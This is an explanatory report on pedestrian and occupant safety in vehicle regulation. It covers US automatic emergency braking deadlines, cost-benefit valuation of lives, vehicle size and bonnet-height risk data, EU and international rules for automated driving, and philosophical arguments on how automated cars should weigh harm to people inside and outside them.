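The United States has gone further on preventing collisions. In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires new light vehicles to warn the driver of an imminent collision and brake if necessary. The system must work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead and prevent collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must work for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), and detect them in both daylight and darkness.

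Unlike braking for another vehicle, braking for a pedestrian almost exclusively protects the person outside the car. The pedestrian half of the rule is therefore one of the few American requirements that make a car's buyer pay for someone else's safety.

In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the rule's warning requirements and corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). Litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left manufacturers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

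On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. NHTSA explained in its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, systems on 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there and may endanger its own occupants and the drivers behind.

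Safety groups objected the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group pointed out that manufacturers had had more than five years' notice and that about 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It also found the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed deployment of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking, and opposed any weakening of the rule's requirements. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposed the delay.

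The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. But a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, and the promise did not cover pedestrians. Many current systems do much better, but a car with automatic braking can still fail to stop for a pedestrian in the dark.

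NHTSA's test results support its view that many cars would fail today. They don't show whether manufacturers could fix the problem by 2029, or whether they would work as hard on it with a later deadline. The harm from a two-year delay would also continue after the delay ended. Americans buy roughly 16 million new light vehicles a year, so more than 30 million would be sold during the delay, and many of those would still be on the road in the 2040s.

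### What a life is worth in a cost-benefit analysis

American agencies compare the costs and benefits of major rules in dollars. To value prevented deaths, they use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the value the US Department of Transportation set for analyses with a base year of 2024.

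Injuries count as fractions of a life, according to their grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale:

| Injury | Fraction of a life | Value at $13.7 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (1) | 0.003 | $41,000 |
| Moderate (2) | 0.047 | $644,000 |
| Serious (3) | 0.105 | $1.4 million |
| Severe (4) | 0.266 | $3.6 million |
| Critical (5) | 0.593 | $8.1 million |
| Fatal or untreatable (6) | 1 | $13.7 million |

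Analysts convert the deaths and injuries a rule prevents into "equivalent lives saved". A severe injury counts as 0.266 of a death, so a softer bonnet that turns a death into a severe injury saves 0.734 of a life. This is one reason the 67 deaths in the head-protection proposal come to fewer equivalent lives. The other is discounting, which gives less value to benefits that arrive later in a vehicle's life. At a discount rate of 3 percent, NHTSA's total was 54.87 equivalent lives a year, which it valued at $653.8 million, or about $11.9 million each. After subtracting annual costs of $60.4 million, it put the net benefit at $593 million. At the newer value of $13.7 million per life, the benefits before costs would be about $752 million.

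The calculation assigns the same dollar value to a death or a given injury whether the victim is a pedestrian or a driver, so the harm weight is 1. The weight is the same even though the truck's buyer pays for the softer bonnet and a stranger benefits.

Regulators can still weigh people's safety unequally through their choice of which harms to regulate. The head-protection standard would cost $1.1 million per equivalent life saved, so rejecting it on cost alone would make sense only if a pedestrian's life were valued at less than 9 percent of the official figure. NHTSA has not rejected the proposal, and it may have left it unfinished for other reasons, such as legal risk or other priorities. But until a rule is in force, manufacturers have no legal reason to spend the $4.

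An analysis can also leave out harm to people outside the car. If a rule for stronger roofs makes drivers more likely to hit pedestrians and nobody estimates by how much, the analyst effectively gives those injuries zero weight, even though the official value of a pedestrian's life hasn't changed.

There is also an argument for regulating harm to outsiders first. Car buyers care about their own safety and will pay for some of it without any law, but they have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The market is therefore likely to neglect more cheap improvements that protect outsiders than ones that protect occupants. The head-protection estimate fits this argument, since few safety measures cost so little per life saved.

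### Who gains and who loses from a heavier vehicle

Neither European nor American safety law puts a price on the danger that a vehicle's weight poses to other people. The usual defence of large vehicles is that they protect the people who buy them. IIHS's *Vehicle size and weight* supports this, showing that driver death rates fall as vehicle size increases, with a similar pattern for weight.

IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) describes a study of crashes between two vehicles, each one to four years old. The researchers estimated how an extra 500 pounds (227 kg) changed the death rates of a vehicle's own drivers and of drivers in the cars it hit. They made separate estimates for vehicles below and above the average weight of 4,000 pounds (1,814 kg).

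The first two columns of figures below show changes in deaths per million vehicles registered for a year. The last column shows the break-even harm weight calculated from them. Making a vehicle heavier reduces total harm only if the harm weight for people in the other car is below this break-even value.

| Vehicle gaining 500 lb | Its own drivers | Drivers of cars it hits | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
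| Car under 4,000 lb | 17 fewer | Less than 1 more | Above 17 |
| SUV under 4,000 lb | 13 fewer | 1 more | About 13 |
| Pickup under 4,000 lb | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more | Below 0.25 |
| Car over 4,000 lb | 2 more | 2 more | None, worse for both |
| SUV over 4,000 lb | Less than 1 more | 2 more | None, worse for both |
| Pickup over 4,000 lb | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more | Below 0.14 |

Extra weight in a small car saves many more people inside than it kills outside, so a regulator who counted everyone equally would welcome it. In a heavy pickup, extra weight kills at least seven people in other cars for each person it saves in the pickup. That is worthwhile to a buyer only if they value a stranger's life at less than a seventh of their own. Ninety-seven percent of late-model pickups in the 2017–22 data weighed more than 4,000 pounds.

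These are statistical associations, and people who buy heavier vehicles may drive differently or on different roads. Extra weight in itself, for instance, seems unlikely to kill more drivers of heavy cars. The study also excludes pedestrians and single-vehicle crashes, in which weight may help or hurt. Its broad pattern still agrees with the momentum formula. Added weight helps a light car a lot by bringing it closer to the rest of the fleet, but if every vehicle became heavier in the same proportion, no vehicle's delta-v would change.

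Manufacturers can make heavy vehicles less dangerous to people in other cars without making them lighter. The stiff front structures of older SUVs and pickups sat higher than those of cars and could ride over them in a crash. From 2009 manufacturers lowered or realigned these structures under a voluntary agreement. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. In 2017–22, they were 20 percent more likely to die. The risk from pickups fell less, from two and a half times that posed by a car to a little under twice.

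### How much a high bonnet adds to the danger

A vehicle's height affects how badly it injures a pedestrian, while its weight makes little difference. A low bonnet strikes the legs and tips the person onto the car, whereas a high one hits above the centre of gravity and pushes them down onto the road, sometimes under the wheels.

Justin Tyndall, an economist at the University of Hawaii, matched the vehicles in more than 3,300 pedestrian crashes to their dimensions. The Autopian reports that front-end height predicted deaths better than weight or wheelbase did, and that each extra 10 cm was associated with a 22 percent higher probability of death. Tyndall estimates that limiting front-end height to 49 inches (about 125 cm) would save 509 lives a year (Ramsey, *Another study relates taller vehicle front ends to more pedestrian deaths*). According to Streetsblog USA's *How Much More Likely a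 Tall Car Is To Kill You* (2024), a stricter limit, at about the height of a modest crossover, would cut pedestrian deaths by nearly 18 percent.

IIHS compared the height and shape of vehicle fronts in nearly 18,000 crashes. Automotive Fleet's *New IIHS Research Shows These Vehicles Pose Greater Risk to Pedestrians* reports that pickups, SUVs and vans with bonnets higher than 40 inches (102 cm) were about 45 percent more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with sloping bonnets 30 inches (76 cm) high or lower. At heights in between, blunt fronts were more dangerous than sloping ones.

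Most of the reports on truck height that circulated in 2026 go back to a *New York Times* investigation published on 21 June. According to beSpacific's *New Study Shows That Tall Hoods Cause Hundreds of Deaths Per Year*, the investigation used federal records of fatal crashes, a federal sample of all crashes, vehicle measurements and registrations. The reporters found that each extra inch of bonnet height raised the odds of a pedestrian's death by 2.8 percent. They estimated that 3,077 more people would have survived from 2016 to 2024 if every bonnet had been three inches lower, and 2,624 more if bonnet heights had been drawn at random from the 2002 fleet.

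At 2.8 percent per inch, the effect compounds to about 11 or 12 percent over 10 cm, roughly half of Tyndall's estimate. Both estimates are well above zero, but the lower one implies that any given height limit would save roughly half as many lives.

The *Times* figures amount to 200 to 400 deaths a year. At $13.7 million per life, that is a loss of $2.7 to $5.5 billion a year that no vehicle standard takes into account. These deaths make up only about 10 percent of the recent increase in pedestrian deaths, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*, so taller vehicles do not explain most of the increase.

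Large vehicles may do more harm than the *Times* estimate suggests, because a tall bonnet and thick pillars can also hide a pedestrian from the driver. The estimate leaves out driveways, car parks and private roads, where drivers are especially likely to hit a small child they can't see. The paper's reporters found that the area hidden from the driver had nearly doubled on the Chevrolet Silverado over two decades and had grown by about 25 percent on the Ford F-150. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Could blind spots larger vehicles be putting pedestrians and cyclists greater risk* that SUVs and vans posed a greater risk to pedestrians than cars did when turning. Manufacturers reply that cameras and automatic braking can make up for a poor view, but these systems don't yet work reliably in the dark.

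Car bonnets are getting higher in Europe too, by about half a centimetre a year. *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, summarises a forecast by the campaign groups T&E and Clean Cities. The two groups expect about 2,600 more deaths among vulnerable road users between 2026 and 2040 if current trends continue than if new cars gradually returned to their size in the early 2010s. A forecast that far ahead is uncertain, but it shows that a car can pass Europe's impact tests and still be part of a trend that makes walking more dangerous.

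### The EU–US trade arrangement

In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. The statement did not change Regulation 2019/2144, so a car sold under normal EU approval still has to pass the pedestrian tests. In June 2026, ETSC was still warning against mutual recognition as a possible result of trade talks.

Full recognition of American standards would affect pedestrians far more than occupants. Europe and the United States both have detailed crash standards for people inside the car, so European buyers would exchange one set of protections for another. The United States has no standard for pedestrian impacts, so a pickup could go on sale in Europe without any test of its bonnet or bumper. Some large American pickups already reach European roads through individual approval, which lets national authorities accept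 alternatives to the usual requirements. ETSC reports that European sales of such pickups rose by 20 percent in 2024.

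## What the law tells automated vehicles about weighing lives

European law on driverless vehicles directly compares an occupant with a pedestrian, which crash standards and braking rules never do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving automated driving systems in vehicles that need no driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves. Three points in its Annex II concern the harm weight.

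### The three points in Annex II

Under point 2.1.1.1, a system that cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". A planner must therefore give a child and a pensioner the same weight. The rule does not set the size of that weight, because being inside or outside the car is a matter of position rather than a personal characteristic, and the regulation covers position separately.

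It is less clear whether a planner may use age to predict injury. The same impact injures older pedestrians more severely, so a planner that used age would tend to steer towards the younger person even if it valued both lives equally. That looks very much like what the rule forbids. The Munich planner avoids the problem by leaving age out.

Under point 2.1.1.2, the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". This most naturally means that the harm weight must be at least 1, so that a death outside counts for at least as much as a death inside. The sentence sets no maximum, so a manufacturer could give a death outside twice the weight. A manufacturer might also argue that "subordinated" means ranked strictly below, and that a weight of 0.9 would therefore comply. That reading is strained, because a planner with a weight of 0.9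 favours the occupant whenever the risks are equal.

In the earlier overtaking example, the break-even weight was 0.75 with one person in the car, so a planner that respects the floor has to give the cyclist more room. With two people it was 1.5, so the rule allows the car either to pass close, as it would at a weight of 1, or to swing out, as it would at a weight of 2. The rule also refers only to life, so it doesn't specify how to weigh a broken leg outside the car against one inside.

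Point 2.1.2 could decide some of these cases. It provides that the vulnerability of road users "should be taken into account by the avoidance/mitigation strategy". A planner with a good injury model arguably does this already, since the pedestrian's much greater injury dominates the calculation even at a weight of 1. But the point could also call for giving pedestrians and cyclists a weight above 1, in addition to counting their greater injury. With two people in the car, a weight of 2 would protect a cyclist whom the injury model alone would not.

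Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, from a law faculty in Bratislava, describes a duty to give priority to vulnerable road users. The provision's wording is weaker than that, because it uses "should" where the neighbouring points use "shall", and because a planner can take vulnerability into account without giving it priority.

The Commission made a trade-off of this kind itself in Annex III, which covers testing. Some driverless shuttles carry standing passengers, whom hard braking can throw to the floor. The annex sets how late another road user can move into the vehicle's lane before the vehicle no longer has to avoid a collision. Its figures fit the formula

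time to collision = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the relative speed, β the assumed braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a shuttle with standing passengers, β is 2.4 m/s² if a vehicle cuts in but 6 m/s² if the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. At a relative speed of 50 km/h, the shuttle has to avoid a vehicle that cuts in 3.05 seconds ahead or more. For a cyclist the limit is about 1.3 seconds.

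So the Commission accepts more danger to standing passengers to protect a cyclist than to protect people in a car. This is consistent with a weight of 1, because a 50 km/h impact is far worse for a cyclist than for people in a car.

All three points appear in the part of Annex II on critical scenarios, or "emergency operation", but overtaking a cyclist is normally ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic, the annex requires the vehicle to keep "appropriate distances" and give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". That puts life above punctuality and damage to the vehicle without comparing one person's life with another's. An approval authority could reasonably apply the floor to lane position too, since small risks on every trip may add up to more harm than rare emergencies, but the text does not clearly require it to.

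### When the total improves and one group does worse

A driverless vehicle must also be free of "unreasonable risk". Article 2 defines this as an increase in "the overall level of risk for the vehicle occupants and other road users" compared with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

Suppose human-driven taxis in a city seriously injure 6 occupants and 4 other people over a given distance, and driverless taxis seriously injure 2 occupants and 5 other people over the same distance. The total falls from 10 to 7, so the risk is not unreasonable, although serious injuries to people outside the taxis rise by 25 percent.

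Point 2.1.1.2 does not close this gap. The switch to driverless taxis spares four people inside the vehicle and injures one more outside, so the break-even weight on an outsider's injury is 4. A system would accept this exchange whether it counted outsiders equally or three times as much. Outsiders can also fare worse for reasons unrelated to the planner's choices, for example if the sensors detect cars more reliably than pedestrians. Closing the gap would require one limit for people inside the vehicle and another for people outside it.

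One clause in Annex III comes closer. If a pedestrian or cyclist crosses too fast for the vehicle to avoid them, the system may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity. The manufacturer must first demonstrate that switching "increases the safety of the vehicle occupants and the other road users". Read strictly, this means both groups must be safer. But the clause and its near-copies elsewhere in the annex apply only to that switch.

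A footnote to Annex II suggests an acceptable total of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would reach ten million hours in 100 days, so that rate would amount to three or four deaths a year. The fleet would stay within the suggested rate whether the people killed were all passengers or all pedestrians.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

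*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), an official guide published by the Commission's research service, goes through the regulation's annexes paragraph by paragraph. Its entry for the part that contains the three points on weighing lives is "No guidance included in this document". DG GROW, the Commission department responsible for the car industry, has planned a second edition, but the topics it lists for that edition are safety management and remote management.

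The guide has much more on overall risk, but it leaves the main choices to the manufacturer, which picks the human-driven service for comparison, the metric and the threshold, and has to justify them. The approval authority reviews the documents and runs spot checks and tests. Ciuffo and colleagues warn against simply adding up the risks that remain after testing, since these tend to arise in rare conditions, but the assessment still produces one global figure for the vehicle.

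A manufacturer's choice of metric can implicitly give some people's harm less weight. The guide lists deaths, injuries, collisions and energy of impact among the possible metrics. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h dissipates about a fourteenth of the energy it would if it hit a stationary car of its own weight. A manufacturer that measured risk by that energy would treat the collision with the pedestrian as one-fourteenth as serious, although the pedestrian is much more likely to die.

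Some of the required scenarios directly protect pedestrians and cyclists. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person, the vehicle has to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, cutting impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h lowers a pedestrian's risk of serious injury from about one in two to about one in six. But ETSC complained that the draft regulation's tests dealt mainly with other vehicles and did not adequately cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

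In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation, adding an annex on automated valet parking and revising a few definitions and procedures. It left Annex II and the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged. It also prepares for unlimited production of self-parking cars, while other driverless models remain capped at 1,500 registrations per type each year. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h, must avoid every collision with road users in its path and often has nobody inside, so its software will seldom have to weigh harm to one person against harm to another.

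### Germany, Britain, China and the United Nations

Other governments and advisory bodies have addressed the same question, with varying legal force.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission's rules (2017) | Advisory | The 2021 statute adopted part of them |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Binding | In force since July 2021 |
| European expert group's recommendations (2020) | Advisory | Published |
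| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding | Passed in May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Chinese ethics guidelines for driving automation | Advisory | Published in July 2025 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding on countries that apply it | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Each country decides what to adopt | Adopted in June 2026 |
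| US federal rule | – | None, though NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance |

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission, which wrote twenty rules. Rule 9 bans distinctions by age, sex or physical condition and forbids offsetting one victim against another, although "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, those "involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

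No harm weight can fully express that last rule. Suppose a driverless car could save its four passengers only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian. A planner with a harm weight of 3 would do it, but the rule forbids it however many passengers there are. The rule is harder to apply to the car that overtakes a cyclist as a truck approaches. The truck driver creates mobility risks just as the car's passengers do, but people could disagree about whether a cyclist does.

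The German statute adopted only part of this. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The EU's ban on such weighting closely follows the German wording. Section 1e has no provision on people inside and outside the vehicle, so the EU's floor of 1 goes further.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by experts advising the Commission, recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. This rule would close the gap in the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, because the driverless taxis in the example above would fail the test until they stopped injuring more people outside the car than conventional driving does. The report also called for automated vehicles to help reduce the existing inequality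 between protected and vulnerable road users, which could justify a weight above 1. Two years later, the Commission adopted the overall comparison instead.

Britain's Act likewise sets goals for overall safety. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles. Both aims could be met even if pedestrians fared worse. The principles could still include a test for each group of road users. In June 2025, the government called for evidence on what the principles should contain.

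The Chinese guidelines, from the Ministry of Science and Technology, put the protection of human life first in general terms. They address research and development and do not assign a numerical weight to an occupant's life relative to anyone else's.

The two UN texts have the widest potential reach. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Regulation 185 then went to the countries that belong to the underlying treaty. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) describes requirements for audited safety management, proof that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitoring after deployment.

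Drafts of the global regulation required an automated system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group. When a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. This wording does not specify whose injuries count towards severity. A system could reduce the total harm by protecting its own passengers while putting a cyclist at greater risk, or by doing the reverse.

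The benchmark of a careful human driver does not set a weight either, because careful drivers differ in how much room they give a cyclist. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the draft guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept, which manufacturers explain how they define and apply, and does not presume that any one approach is better.

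UN experts have also discussed who counts as a road user. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed including animals in the definition. According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the UN group postponed the matter to a later session. The German commission had grouped animals with property, saying a vehicle should harm either if that spares a person.

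Some newer systems use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from perception to decisions. In October 2026 Japan warned, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that such a model gives little insight into how it reaches a decision. This difficulty affects every rule about weighting. An inspector can search a conventional planner for a term that discounts people outside the car, but a single neural network may have no such term, so the inspector would have to infer the weight from how the vehicle drives.

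### The United States

The United States has no federal regulation of automated driving systems comparable to the EU's, as Sidley noted in early 2026, and NHTSA has since worked on voluntary guidance. In July 2026 the agency asked for comments on fifteen possible chapters, with a deadline a year later. The chapter titles listed by GlobalAutoRegs range from work zones to crashworthiness, and none refers to the balance between occupants and other people. An earlier NHTSA proposal, described in Covington's *NHTSA proposes new autonomous vehicle program* (2025), would have created a review programme that companies could choose to join. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles.

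NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles included a section on ethics, which asked developers to be open about how their software resolves conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law. The guidance that replaced the policy in 2017 dropped the section.

The UN texts are unlikely to fill the gap. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the agreement behind the global regulation is expected to start incorporating it, but can decline by giving written reasons. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its regulations.

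Part of the obstacle is that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal law requires safety standards that they can check objectively. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected on that ground to the "competent and careful" benchmark and to a flat ban on causing collisions. The European phrase "shall not be subordinated" would face the same objection. A separate limit on injuries per million miles to people outside the vehicle would be easier to measure, but only once a fleet was on the road. For now, American developers decide for themselves how much weight to give harm to people outside the vehicle, subject to state traffic law and the risk of being sued by anyone who is hurt.

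## Who should bear the risk: the ethical arguments

The law leaves the choice of harm weight largely open. The EU's rule seems to require a weight of at least 1 but sets no maximum, and American law sets no weight. Philosophers have argued for weights below, at and above 1, and some think no single number can be right.

The ethical arguments can lead to different choices in a case like this one. An automated car with one passenger approaches a crossing on a green light, within the speed limit. A pedestrian steps out against the signal, too late for the car to stop. Suppose that braking in the lane would give the pedestrian a 30 percent chance of a serious injury and the passenger almost none. Swerving into a wall would spare the pedestrian but give the passenger a 20 percent chance of a serious injury. The two options are about equal if an injury to the pedestrian is given 0.67 times the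 weight of an injury to the passenger (0.20 / 0.30), which is the break-even weight.

### Equal weight

The simplest argument starts from impartial concern for persons:

1. Everyone's life and health matter equally.
2. Being inside or outside a car does not change how much someone matters.
3. When somebody has to bear a risk, the car should take the path with the least expected harm, counting each person's harm alike.

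The harm weight should therefore be 1, and the car should swerve.

People can count equally without many small losses outweighing one grave injury. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rockslide that would destroy a thousand parked cars. The driver should set off the rockslide, because no car owner's claim is strong enough to compete with the cyclist's.

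The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reached the same weight from self-interest. Each buyer does better with a car that puts its own occupants first, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys such a car, everyone is worse off than if all cars minimised total harm, so rational buyers should want a compulsory rule. Since nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash, each buyer should treat all *N* positions as equally likely. Their expected welfare is then

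EU = Σ (1/*N*) · U_i,

where U_i is the welfare of the person in position *i*. This is also the average welfare of everyone involved, so the selfish choice and the impartial one coincide.

However, the assumption of equal chances is doubtful. People who walk everywhere or go everywhere by car already know whether they would be inside or outside the car in a collision. Self-interest would lead the walker to prefer a weight above 1 and the motorist a weight below 1.

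In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) object that the same reasoning would justify a "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. In the lottery, whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, yet almost nobody would accept the scheme. Hübner and White argue that, for the same reason, a car must not drive into a café to save people on the road. They propose minimising harm among people "involved" in the crash and giving special protection to the "uninvolved".

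They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" without choosing between them, although the choice changes the outcome in the hard case. The first definition covers anyone who would be unharmed if the car took no evasive action. That includes the passenger, so the car may not swerve into the wall. The second covers people who never accepted the dangers of traffic, such as those in the café. The passenger and the pedestrian have both entered traffic, so neither is uninvolved, harm minimisation applies, and the car swerves.

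Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, uses fairness to defend a similar position, that cars should first minimize total harm and then spread the remaining risk evenly, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. In one of Berkey's cases, a bus carrying 31 people has strayed into an automated car's lane on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of going over the edge. If the car drives into the rock wall, its one occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying and the bus is almost certainly safe. To justify keeping going on the basis of deaths alone, the car would have to give each person on the bus less than 0.004 times the weight it gives its occupant.

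### Priority for occupants

The case for giving the pedestrian a weight below 1 usually combines three claims. First, a manufacturer has special duties to the customers who trust it with their lives. Second, people may give some priority to their own survival, and few people think a driver must always die to save a stranger. Third, an automated car acts on its passenger's behalf, so the manufacturer's duty and the passenger's permission both apply to it. A buyer and a manufacturer could also write this priority into a contract. On this view, the car should brake in its lane if it gives the pedestrian a weight below 0.67.

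A Mercedes-Benz safety manager, Christoph von Hugo, appeared to endorse this view in an interview with *Car and Driver* in October 2016. He said that if a car could definitely save one person, it should save that one, meaning the person inside. Headlines from the period, collected in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023), included the claim that Mercedes planned to let its cars kill pedestrians. Daimler, then the parent company, replied that the remark had given a false impression. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law did not allow choosing one person over another.

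Von Hugo argued that engineers can predict what will happen to people inside their own car better than what will happen to anyone else. But expected harm already includes the probability of each outcome, so a planner that also gave people outside the car less weight because their outcomes are less certain would count that uncertainty twice.

Kauppinen objects that a programmer doesn't share the driver's permission to put their own life first. Suppose a car goes out of control through no fault of the driver and heads for someone sunbathing in a park. Morality might not require the driver to steer into a ravine and die. But a programmer writing code months earlier is in no danger and has no special tie to either person. Asking a passenger to accept a minute chance of dying in a rare emergency is also much less demanding than asking a driver to accept almost certain death. The contract argument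 is flawed for a simpler reason, since the pedestrian is not a party to the contract.

Berkey also objects that if automated cars are expensive at first and favour their occupants, richer people will shift risk onto poorer people in ordinary cars. He argues that it is wrong for any manufacturer to be the first to sell such a car, but that once one has, its competitors may probably do the same.

Defenders can reply by limiting the priority. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, treat every road user as having a claim on the car. They accept that a passenger may expect some partiality, but only as one consideration among several. Their "threshold egoist" setting protects the passenger unless a higher-ranked road user faces a severe risk, and their "risk-averse altruist" setting protects the higher-ranked road user unless the passenger faces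 one. Both people in the hard case face a severe risk by the usual threshold, a 10 percent chance of a MAIS3+ injury. So even if the pedestrian ranks higher, neither setting's basic rule settles what the car should do.

### Priority for people outside

Kauppinen's main argument supports a weight above 1. In shortened form, it runs:

1. People who choose to travel by car, when they have a reasonable alternative, know that the trip could force a serious risk on someone.
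2. Anyone who knowingly and voluntarily creates such a situation is to some degree *liable*, which means that they lose some of their right not to suffer the resulting harm.
3. A person sunbathing in a park beside the road is not liable.
4. A third party who can direct the harm at either person should normally direct it at the one who is liable.
5. The programmer is a third party.

By default, then, programmers should make the car put the larger share of the risk on its user.

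*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* reports that philosophers widely assume that driving is a clear example of a permissible risk. That seems to count against the second premise, and Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin likewise argue that a user whose car crashes has done nothing that other users haven't and is simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that liability doesn't require blame. The careful passenger did nothing wrong but, unlike the sunbather, made a choice that led to the danger.

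Since a careful passenger is liable only to a low degree, Kauppinen thinks the passenger and the sunbather should ideally share the burden. A crash can't be split between them, so the software would have to choose at random whom to endanger. Where the two face equal danger, Kauppinen suggests, the car might have a four-fifths chance of endangering the passenger and a one-fifth chance of endangering the sunbather. A planner that minimised a weighted sum of risks could not reproduce this, because any fixed weight above 1 on the sunbather's risk would make it endanger the passenger every time.

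Berkey reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the risks road users impose on each other. Pedestrians expose others to almost no risk and cyclists to relatively little, while people in cars expose others to a substantial risk of death for their own benefit. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak made a related case about vehicle choice in *Vehicles and Crashes* (2004), arguing that drivers of large SUVs impose extra danger on people in smaller cars without adequate justification.

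The argument is weaker for passengers with no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen says a driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital is fully excused, and by the same reasoning a blind person in a town without buses would have little or no liability for taking a driverless taxi. The argument also doesn't justify favouring people in other cars, who impose the same kind of risk. In the hard case, a weight above 1 means the car should swerve, but the pedestrian in that case, unlike the sunbather, helped create the danger.

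### A discount for those who create the danger

In another of Kauppinen's cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit one man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not swerve, even though swerving would put fewer people at risk. He thinks the driver should swerve if the three are instead marathon runners whom a misleading sign sent onto a road open to traffic.

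Responsibility requires that the person could have known that the action might create a dangerous situation, could have done something else at reasonable cost, and acted voluntarily. The students meet all three conditions, but the runners are not responsible because they fail the first. In the hard case, an adult who sees the red signal and steps out anyway meets all three. The passenger is slightly liable for choosing to travel by car, but the pedestrian is more liable, so Kauppinen's principle favours braking in the lane.

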